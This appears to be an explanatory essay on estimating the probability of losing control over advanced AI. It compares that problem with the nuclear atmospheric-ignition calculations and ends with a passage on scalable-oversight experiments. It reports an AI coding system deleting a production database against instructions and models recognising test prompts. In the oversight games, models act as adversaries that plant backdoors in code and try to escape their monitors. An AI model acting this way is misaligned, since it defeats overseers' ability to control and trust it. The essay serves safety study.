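# Estimating the probability of losing control over advanced AI, and the comparison with nuclear risk calculations

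## What a probability of losing control would measure

Loss of control over artificial intelligence means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised the possibility in the early days of computing, and researchers and company heads have since estimated its probability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three co-authors proposed estimating this probability before anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI system well beyond human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. They named it the Compton constant after the physicist Arthur Compton, who, in a story they call apocryphal, calculated the risk of the first atomic test beforehand.

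Losing control over advanced AI is not yet a well-defined event, so it is unclear what a probability of it would measure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that much of the literature never explains what control is or what exactly people lose when they lose it.

### What counts as losing control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, defines loss of control as general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible". This is slightly wider than an irrecoverable loss, because it includes cases where people regain control but suffer ruinous losses. It excludes what the review calls passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer direct what happens.

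The European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) sets a lower threshold. It describes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require the loss to be lasting. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this is one of four risks that providers must always assess under the Code.

The gap between the two definitions is large enough to move a probability from one end of the scale to the other. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, point to a coding system that wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Its users had failed to direct it reliably. On the Code's wording, then, one can argue that loss of control has already happened, and the probability of at least one case is simply 1. On the Report's wording the incident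 does not come close, because the users could easily take back control. (Stix and colleagues were comparing the Code with the Report's 2025 edition, which required "no clear path to regaining control"; the newer wording leaves the contrast standing.)

Losing control is also a different event from human extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even where people can never regain control, the result need not be extinction; it might be the permanent marginalisation of humanity. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four ended in extinction, and the other eight in outcomes such as engineered pandemics, war and failures of critical infrastructure. Four in twelve may overstate the share that end in extinction, because the damage from extinction is the easiest to estimate,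 which makes those scenarios more likely to be counted than partial disasters with less clear effects.

Nor does extinction through AI require loss of control. A group of people could order a perfectly obedient system to design a pathogen. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, the relation is:

P(extinction through AI) = P(loss of control) × P(extinction through AI | loss of control) + P(extinction through AI while people keep control)

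Many of the best-known figures, known as p(doom), belong on or near the left-hand side. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes them as experts' best guesses at the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe or apocalypse. Converting such a figure into a probability of losing control requires the other two terms.

### Condition, period and outcome

An estimate needs a condition and a period as well as an outcome. The condition might be that someone builds a superintelligence. An estimate without that condition must also account for the chance that nobody builds one. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) includes the period in one of her definitions of risk, which is the probability that a system or procedure fails in a given time frame.

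Suppose one newspaper quotes a forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 30 per cent, and another quotes a forecaster who puts it at 1 per cent. Both figures are invented. The first is the probability that people lose control by 2100 if someone builds a superintelligence by then. The second is the unconditional probability that an AI system outside human control causes human extinction by 2040. One person could hold both views, although they sound like those of an alarmist and a sceptic. She might think there is a 50 per cent chance that someone builds a superintelligence by 2040, a 10 per cent chance that people lose control of it by then if someone does, and a 20 per cent chance of extinction by then if they lose control. Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1 per cent. Her other figure can be 30 per cent because it covers sixty more years, counts loss of control without extinction,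 and assumes that someone builds a superintelligence.

Periods can mislead in the other direction too, when a small risk recurs. Tegmark and his co-authors defined their constant for a single instance of oversight, and in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* they also give the conversion to a longer period. If instances come at regular intervals τ, if each fails with the same probability p, and if any failure is permanent, the probability that people still have control after a time t is:

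P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If p is 1 per cent and τ is one month, ten years contain 120 instances. The probability of keeping control through all of them is 0.99^120, or about 0.30, so the probability of having lost control by then is about 70 per cent. It passes 50 per cent after 69 months. The formula assumes that the instances are independent and that p stays constant, which is a strong assumption because both the systems and the methods of overseeing them would change over ten years.

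### Frequency, deduction and belief

Two people can agree on the condition, period and outcome and still mean different things by "1 per cent", because "probability" has more than one sense. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of a probability: inductive, deductive and subjective. Each corresponds to a different sense of the word.

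A probability in the first sense is a long-run frequency. An engineer who has seen a type of valve stick 3 times in 10,000 openings expects about the same rate from the next batch. Her prediction requires a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the frequency of a new event. Narayanan and Kapoor object that existential risk from AI has no such class.

We can also derive a probability from a theory, before any trial. If we assume that two dice are fair and do not influence each other, we can calculate that the probability of a double six is 1 in 36. The answer is only as good as the assumptions, and we could not tell from the calculation if the dice were loaded.

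The third sense is degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a paper that grew out of work on nuclear reactors, define it using a lottery basket. A blindfolded person is about to draw one coupon from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. By convention, the confidence that anyone should feel in drawing 632 or lower is a probability of 0.632. Someone who gives a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow then means that she is as confident in the horse as in the draw. Her statement has a clear meaning even though the race happens only once and there is no frequency to consult. Kaplan and Garrick hold that people need probabilities precisely when data are scarce.

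Kaplan and Garrick also held that two rational people with the same total evidence must arrive at the same probability, which would make degrees of belief objective. AI is a difficult case for this claim. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction through loss of control plausible while others find such outcomes implausible, though both groups can read the same published research. Kaplan and Garrick could reply that the experts differ in their background knowledge. They surely do, but then no two real experts ever have the same total evidence, and the claim gives little help in deciding which of them to believe.

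The senses can also combine, since a person may hold degrees of belief about a frequency she does not know. If the 1 per cent risk at each monthly instance of oversight is a frequency, the risk builds up to 70 per cent in ten years. But the forecaster may instead mean that she is 99 per cent sure the method of oversight is sound and will always work, and 1 per cent sure that it is unsound and will fail at the first use. In that case, 120 instances carry the same total risk as one, 1 per cent. Making fewer attempts would reduce the risk a great deal in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

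### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

Even a fully specified probability is only part of a risk. To analyse a risk, in Kaplan and Garrick's account, is to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. An analyst writes the answers as rows of a table, each with a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the whole table:

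R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

In "On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (1981), Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certain death of one person both give one expected death, but hardly anyone would regard them as the same risk. They recommended ranking the scenarios by severity and adding up the probabilities from the worst one downwards. This produces a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. They wrote that "a single number is not a big enough concept" and asked for a family of these curves, to show how unsure the analyst is about each probability.

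By that standard, a single probability of losing control combines many scenarios that should be listed separately, each with its own likelihood and severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the same three-part approach to AI, in which analysts set out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimate likelihood and severity along that path. It finds that most published attempts at estimation only measure what a model can do. A capability score is an input to a risk model and measures neither harm nor its likelihood. Damage estimates are also scarce. Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in the literature but could estimate the damage for only 12.

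The table also leaves out scenarios that nobody has thought of. Critics had raised this objection to an official 1975 study of reactor accidents, and Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a row labelled "other" and giving it a probability like any other row. They argued that if reactors have run for many years without an unlisted kind of accident, that record limits how probable such accidents can be. This is a fair answer for reactors, but superintelligence has no operating record, and its "other" row probably has to cover more scenarios. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that engineers can specify and bound the ways in which a nuclear plant or an aircraft fails, whereas frontier AI systems have general abilities and work in open-ended surroundings.

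### What a clean record can show

Where there are trials to count, a short rule tells how much comfort to take from a record without failures. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes, and one can ask which value of p would make it a 1-in-20 surprise:

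(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. Statisticians call 3/n the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the failure rate, and they call the shortcut the rule of three. For n = 1,000 it gives 0.3 per cent, while the exact formula gives 0.299 per cent. The shortcut is close even at n = 20, where it gives 15 per cent and the exact formula gives 14 per cent.

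*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applies the rule to published series of keyhole gallbladder and appendix removals in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the records were still compatible with such an injury in as many as 0.4% to 12% of operations.

A thousand trials without a failure would be unlikely if the failure rate were much above 0.3 per cent, but the true rate may be far lower, or zero. A rate of 0.3 per cent would still matter if the trials continued, because the next thousand would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

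All this depends on the trials being independent and resembling the situation of interest. A thousand tests of an AI system may satisfy neither condition. One flaw could affect every test in the same way, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Good behaviour in a thousand tests may therefore be weak evidence of good behaviour in use.

### Why people turn to nuclear history

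There have been no trials with a superintelligence, so n is zero, and people might not be able to repeat the first one. Those who want a number anyway look to nuclear history, where physicists and engineers faced a similar problem and left calculations behind. During the Second World War, before any atomic bomb had been tested, physicists used theory to deduce whether the first one could set the atmosphere alight. Reactor engineers later calculated the probability of a rare large accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. According to Jackson and colleagues, the official Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes or forward to its outcomes. Cold War analysts tried to estimate the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion or a nuclear war from a record that contained neither.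 Reactors have since run for decades, so the probabilities calculated for them can be compared with the accidents that followed.

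## Calculating from physical theory: could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere dates from July 1942, three years before the first bomb test. A small group of theorists was meeting at Berkeley, California, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. They had been asked to think about a fission bomb, which works by splitting heavy nuclei such as uranium. Teller was already more interested in using the heat of a fission explosion to make light nuclei join together, a process called fusion.

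Light nuclei release energy when they fuse. But their positive charges repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at great speed, which requires a very high temperature. Nitrogen, the main ingredient of air, is light enough to release energy this way. Teller asked whether an exploding bomb could make the nitrogen around it fuse. If that fusion heated the neighbouring air enough to make it fuse as well, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

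Oppenheimer took the risk of igniting the atmosphere seriously enough to cross half the country by train to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory and was the leading expert on how very hot gases cool by radiation. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes the visit, which took place at Compton's holiday house on a lake in Michigan. According to Compton's memoirs, the two men concluded that further experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite.

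Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem himself. In a 1991 interview, printed in the science journalist John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and quickly persuading both Teller and Oppenheimer. Philip Ball's *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, adds that Bethe had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Konopinski later studied the question in more detail at Los Alamos, and Bethe thought that this settled it.

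By the time of the first atomic test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, igniting the atmosphere had become a joke, and Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on it. But when James Conant, the president of Harvard, watched the test, the flash lasted so much longer than he expected that he thought for an instant the atmosphere had caught fire. Wiescher and Langanke hold that the physicists could not yet call ignition impossible, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Teller wrote to Fermi that October that there was "not the remotest possibility" that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the air, but that the risk had been greater at the first test, when their conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time and had a motive to make the earlier test look worse, so his remark about that test is weak evidence of how he felt before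 Trinity.

In March 1946, when the US Navy was about to explode atomic bombs at sea, Bethe (1946) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that they could not ignite the air or the ocean. A bomb contains so much inert material that the air or water around it reaches only about a million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even there, protons take millions of years to use up the carbon, which is too slow for an explosion by a factor of at least 10¹⁴. At that temperature, the most probable reactions would also produce too little energy to replace what is lost as radiation, by a factor of at least 10²⁶. Bethe used the stars only as supporting evidence, because estimates of their inner temperatures themselves depend on theory.

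### How the 1946 calculation works

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, contains the fullest early calculation. The report, usually known as LA-602, dates from August 1946, a year after the test. The wartime checks may not have taken exactly the same steps.

The three men reduced the question to a comparison of two rates. Suppose that something has heated a region of air to a given temperature. Fusing nitrogen adds energy to the region, and radiation removes it. If more leaves than arrives, the region cools and the reaction dies. For the reaction to spread, the air must satisfy:

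energy gained from fusion per second > energy lost as radiation per second

They knew the gain only roughly. Their answer was a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable".

The gain depends on how often nitrogen nuclei fuse and how much energy each fusion releases. The fusion rate depends on the temperature, the density of the air and the cross section, which is the target area that one nucleus presents to another. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had no measurement of the cross section, so they used the full geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, as if every pair that touched would fuse. In one version of the calculation they kept this value even for slow collisions, in which electrical repulsion would nearly always hold the nuclei apart. In a milder version they let it fall at low speeds, as quantum theory predicts. They took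 the energy of each fusion to be 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the amount released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus. Two nitrogen nuclei can also merge whole into silicon, which releases more energy, but this happens rarely, and the extra energy leaves as gamma rays, which would not help to keep the reaction going. The three physicists also assumed at first that all of the 17.7 MeV stayed where the fusion had produced it.

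The heated air loses energy through its electrons. Fast nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and electrons that swerve past nuclei give off X-rays, known as bremsstrahlung, or braking radiation. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. The electrons settle at a temperature below that of the nuclei, where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also considered a hot region so large that radiation could not escape. The reaction would then have to fill the whole region with radiation at the same temperature, but the energy it produced would be too small for that by many powers of ten. This case was worth covering because the Trinity fireball was opaque at its height, as Wiescher and Langanke point out.

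They defined the safety factor as the ratio of the two rates:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

It stayed above 1 at every temperature but fell quickly as the temperature rose, a decline that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called a "disquieting feature". Its lowest value was about 1.6, just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV, according to the passage reproduced in Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*. (Physicists often state temperatures as energies, and 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees.)

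A safety factor of 1.6 looks small, because energy gain would have matched energy loss at 10 MeV if nitrogen had fused 1.6 times as readily as they assumed. But they had deliberately chosen an extreme cross section, and no bomb could heat the air to anywhere near 10 MeV. Wiescher and Langanke estimate that the air around a bomb reaches a few million degrees, which is tens of thousands of times cooler.

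The hot region would also have to be big. The fast helium nuclei travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so from a much smaller sphere they would carry off the energy that the reaction needs to keep going. A sphere of air with a radius of 57 metres contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each has an average energy of 3/2 × 10 = 15 MeV. To heat the nuclei alone would therefore take:

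4 × 10³¹ × 15 MeV = 6 × 10³² MeV ≈ 23,000 megatons of TNT

Trinity released about 20 kilotons, so this is the energy of more than a million Trinity bombs. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most 1 per cent of a bomb's energy would heat the air in the required way, which raises the number to more than a hundred million. At that scale, Compton scattering would be another obstacle, because light escaping from a very large volume of hot air collides with electrons and takes still more energy from them.

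The report concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory. It allows for a distant possibility that "some other less simple mode of burning" could sustain itself in the atmosphere. It adds that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe, through the shock to the Earth and the radioactive contamination of the air.

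In a comment printed in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, reports that Teller had another group repeat the calculation from first principles in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test. Gregory Breit and his colleagues improved some of the methods and reached essentially the same conclusion. At about the same time, the Oak Ridge laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing cross sections. Because of secrecy, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data were needed. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measurements showed nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his co-authors had assumed.

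### The three-in-a-million figure

LA-602 contains energies, temperatures and ratios, but no probability of ignition. The famous probability appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck wrote that Compton would not have proceeded if calculation had shown the chance of vaporising the Earth to be more than "approximately three in one million". By her account, the figures were "slightly less" and the project continued. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage.

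Buck's article gives three in a million as the limit that Compton set, but gives no number for the result of the calculation. Later accounts confuse the limit with the result and also change the figure. Horgan writes that Compton approved the test after calculating the odds at slightly less than one in three million. One in three million is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is one ninth of Buck's figure of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The Compton constant takes its name from this story.

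Even the original version is open to doubt. Many of Compton's remarks in the article repeat his 1956 memoirs almost word for word, and Ball wonders how much of the interview really took place. Bethe said that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculation nor Konopinski's much better one. Compton may still have named a limit without seeing the calculations, but nobody has produced a wartime document in which a physicist calculates a probability of three in a million, or any other probability.

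Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, revived Buck's figure in 1975. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* he warned of an "ultimate catastrophe" in which a bomb ignited the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans, and he cited the figure as the accepted risk. Bethe replied in 1976 that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Roger Batzel, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, told the government much the same.

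Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a fuller treatment in 1979. They worked out the conditions under which a nuclear detonation could spread through an atmosphere or an ocean, and found that the Earth's air and seas come nowhere near meeting them. The oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and a bomb of some 20 million megatons to ignite them. The largest bomb ever exploded yielded about 50 megatons. Wellerstein's comment mistakenly gives the 20 million megaton figure as 200 million.

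Bethe was right that the calculation does not yield a probability. Hot nitrogen either gains energy faster than it loses it or does not, so repeating the test a million times would not produce three ignitions. In the previous section's terms, there is no frequency to estimate, but one can still have a degree of belief about whether the deduction is correct. Bethe conceded in 1946 that some scientists might see a "remote chance" of an error in the theories of physics that would invalidate the prediction. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by the time Horgan interviewed him, and played down the concern that had existed in 1945.

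### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include this kind of doubt in an estimate. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really giving its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

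The experts supply P(X | A), the probability of the disaster if their argument is sound. Everyone else wants to know P(X), which also includes the chance that the argument fails and the disaster happens.

We can try this on Buck's figure, treating it for the moment as a genuine result. Suppose that the calculated risk is 3 × 10⁻⁶, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and that an unsound argument would leave a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. Then:

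P(X) = (3 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁵ = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵

The total risk is 13 in a million, about three quarters of which comes from possible error. With a limit of three in a million, the test would have gone ahead based on the calculated risk alone, but not on the total. More precise arithmetic would hardly have helped, because even if the calculated risk were exactly zero, as Bethe maintained, the other ten in a million would remain.

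Ord and colleagues defend the 1 in 1,000 figure with evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. They cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to the leading ones. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though lives are at stake and the sums are fairly simple. Neither biomedical researchers nor hospital staff are much like a team of physicists checking a bomb, so the evidence supports a rough order of magnitude at best.

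They also separate the places where an argument can fail. The background theory may be inadequate (T stands for its being adequate), the model built on the theory may leave out something important (M), or somebody may slip in the calculation (C). Treating slips in calculation as independent of the other two, they write:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because a calculation mixed imperial and metric units.

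P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound, is much harder to estimate, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. For ignition, 1 in 100 is probably far too high. The steps of LA-602 provide redundancy, so a mistake in one would not necessarily lead to disaster. For example, if nitrogen had fused twice as readily as LA-602 assumed, a bomb still could not have heated enough air to start ignition. With a value of 1 in a million, the error term shrinks from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ and no longer matters. The formula's usefulness therefore depends on this input, which is largely a guess here.

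Some critics think that the argument would rule out every action, because no safety argument is ever certain. Nobody can strictly prove, for example, that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any mechanism by which a dropped pencil could do this, so refusing to drop it is just as likely to end the world, and the two fears cancel out. This seems right about the pencil, but Trinity was different because Teller had described a mechanism by which the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and there was no comparable mechanism by which not exploding it could do so. In such a case somebody has to estimate the error term and try to reduce it.

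The best way to do so is to find a second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and the two are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in a million. In the example above, the error term would fall from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸. Full independence is rare. Breit's group started again from first principles but used the same nuclear physics as everyone else. The Oak Ridge measurements were more useful because they replaced an assumption with an observation.

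Safety arguments for particle colliders give an idea of how often such repairs are necessary. One analysis put the risk that a collider on Long Island would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in it. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing a mistake, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did contain a flaw, because it relied partly on the survival of the Moon and stars under natural bombardment by cosmic rays. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so that survival is weaker evidence than it looks. The error was harmless, since their corrected estimate was even lower,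 at less than 10⁻¹² a year.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes a similar case involving black holes. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider, then under construction near Geneva, could make them under certain assumptions. Its operator, CERN, then argued that any black holes would evaporate at once. After a leading physicist questioned this, CERN commissioned a new analysis that did not depend on evaporation. Ord and colleagues admire that analysis because it gives several arguments, each of which applies if the previous one fails. Johnson, a legal scholar, sees a series of confident conclusions that experts replaced whenever one failed, and notes that all five members of CERN's safety group worked in its own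 theory division. Both readings fit the facts, and the final argument may well be strong, but the history is a reason not to have put P(not A) anywhere near zero in 1999.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model. The designers understood the relevant theory but had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient of the fuel, which produced most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

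The surprise briefly revived the old fear. *Experiment in Annihilation* (Shapiro, 1954) collected press reports from the months after the test. (Harold Shapiro, who wrote under a pseudonym, is Max Tegmark's father.) One, from *Newsweek*, reported that atomic scientists were wondering whether the bomb had set off a small chain reaction in the hydrogen of the air and sea. It had not, but the public had just learned that the experts could be badly wrong about their own bomb, and most of the work on ignition was still secret.

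The size of the Castle Bravo error should not lower anyone's confidence in LA-602. The designers were wrong about the bomb's energy by a factor of between two and four, which would make no difference to ignition, where the shortfall was a factor of many millions. The kind of error is more worrying, because a reaction that nobody had thought to include might have produced the "less simple mode of burning". Wiescher and Langanke point out that LA-602 did leave out a reaction, in which neutrons from the bomb turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon. This reaction consumes neutrons and cannot sustain itself, so it posed no danger of ignition. But by the 1960s, it had caused weapons tests to double the proportion of radioactive carbon in the air worldwide.

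The two calculations also had different aims. The designers of Castle Bravo wanted to predict its yield, and their prediction could miss in either direction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit, so they chose the more dangerous value wherever they were unsure. The Oak Ridge measurements showed that their estimate of the fusion rate was also wrong, but on the safe side.

### What made a bound possible

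That method depended on knowing what ignition would require. Nitrogen nuclei would have to fuse and release energy faster than the hot air lost it, and the physicists could check these requirements separately. The method also depended on quantities that could be measured, although by 1945 nobody had measured the most important one, how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Once Oak Ridge had an accelerator, experimenters could measure this without setting off an explosion.

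Most importantly, the physicists knew which assumptions would raise the risk. A larger cross section, more energy per fusion, or less energy lost to radiation would each make runaway fusion more likely. They could therefore be pessimistic at every step and still learn something from the answer. With a superintelligence, it is often unclear which assumption is the pessimistic one. A system that understood people better might be easier to instruct, or it might be better at deceiving its supervisors. Without an account of how control would fail, an analyst who wanted to exaggerate the danger would not know whether to assume that the system understood people well or poorly.

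## Oversight experiments and the Compton constant

Where theory cannot supply a bound, one can still try experiment. Researchers can have weak AI systems supervise somewhat stronger ones where failure does no harm, count the failures, and extend the trend to systems that nobody has built yet. Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark did this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which they presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. (A scaling law is a formula for how performance changes as AI systems become larger or more capable.)

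Scalable oversight is the use of weaker, trusted AI systems to help supervise stronger ones. People may be unable to check a superintelligence directly, but they might be able to do so through a chain of intermediaries, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Engels and colleagues observed that many leading AI companies had embraced this idea on mostly qualitative arguments, although regulators hold aircraft and nuclear reactors to numerical limits. They wanted to know how often this kind of oversight would fail.

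### Four games

Each experiment is a game between a supervising model, the Guard, and an adversary, Houdini. In Mafia, a party game, the Guard plays five villagers and Houdini plays a secret killer. The villagers win if they vote out the killer, and the killer wins if it survives until only one villager is left. In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard wins if it picks the correct one. In Backdoor Code, Houdini plants a hidden flaw in a working program and wins if the flaw works and the Guard does not report it when reviewing the code. In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model, the Narrator, decides who wins.

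Between February and April 2025, 14 language models played these games against one another in both roles, except that one model was left out of Debate and another, which often refused to play, was left out of Wargames. The debates covered 80 questions from four existing collections, and the judge could not see the texts the answers depended on. For Backdoor Code, the researchers used 225 programs. They asked the Guard for five separate verdicts on each flaw that worked and took the majority.

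### From wins to ratings

To compare the players, Engels and his co-authors gave them Elo ratings, scores taken from chess in which the difference between two players predicts how often each wins. If the Guard has rating G in a game and Houdini has rating H, then:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A Guard rated 200 points below Houdini should win 24 per cent of the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below only 9 per cent. Every model received two ratings in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, because a model that is good at catching others may be poor at escaping. The researchers chose the ratings that best reproduced the observed wins and losses.

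They also measured each model's general intelligence, using its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The ratings ranged from 1103 for the weakest model, a small version of Llama, to 1377 for the strongest, a version of ChatGPT-4o.

The next step was to relate general intelligence to skill at a particular game. Engels and his co-authors proposed a line with a flat part at each end. If x is a model's general rating, its rating r at the game is:

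r(x) = c, for x below x₁

r(x) = c + m(x − x₁), for x between x₁ and x₂

r(x) = c + m(x₂ − x₁), for x above x₂

Below x₁ the player is too weak to play properly, and small gains in intelligence make no difference. Between x₁ and x₂ skill rises steadily, and the slope m is the number of points of game skill gained for each point of general intelligence. Above x₂ the player has mastered the game and cannot improve further.

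A counting game illustrates why the upper plateau exists. Two players start at 1 and take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by ending her turns on 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. A very weak model cannot follow the rules reliably, a better one sometimes finds good moves by chance, and one that has found the winning sequence cannot improve by becoming more capable. The 14 models' ratings at this game followed all three phases, with an advantage for the first player on the upper plateau.

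In the oversight games, the researchers included a plateau only where it improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameter. In Mafia and Wargames, both Guards and Houdinis improved with general intelligence, but Guards improved faster. The Houdini ratings in Wargames followed their line less closely, however. In Debate, only the judges improved. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis started well below Guards but gained more from each extra point of intelligence, so a future model might be better at planting flaws than at finding them.

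Three of the four trends therefore favour the supervisor. This is encouraging for designers of oversight methods, but the comparison is between a Guard and a Houdini of equal general intelligence. If the aim were to oversee a superintelligence, the first Guard would be far less intelligent than the system at the end of the chain.

### Nested oversight

Engels and his co-authors call the chain nested scalable oversight. A trusted Guard oversees a stronger Houdini, and if it succeeds, that Houdini becomes the Guard for the next and stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so for n steps the probability of overall success is a product:

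P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p comes from the Elo formula. The result depends on the slopes and on two gaps between the first Guard and the final Houdini. The general gap, Δg, is the difference in their general intelligence. The domain gap, Δd, is how much better the final Houdini is at escaping than the first Guard is at guarding. If both slopes are 1 and the steps are of equal size, the product becomes:

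P(success) = [1 + 10^((Δd − Δg + Δg/n)/400)]^(−n)

Suppose the general gap is 400 and the domain gap is 0. With a single step, the first Guard faces the final Houdini directly. They are equally good at the game, so oversight succeeds with probability 0.50.

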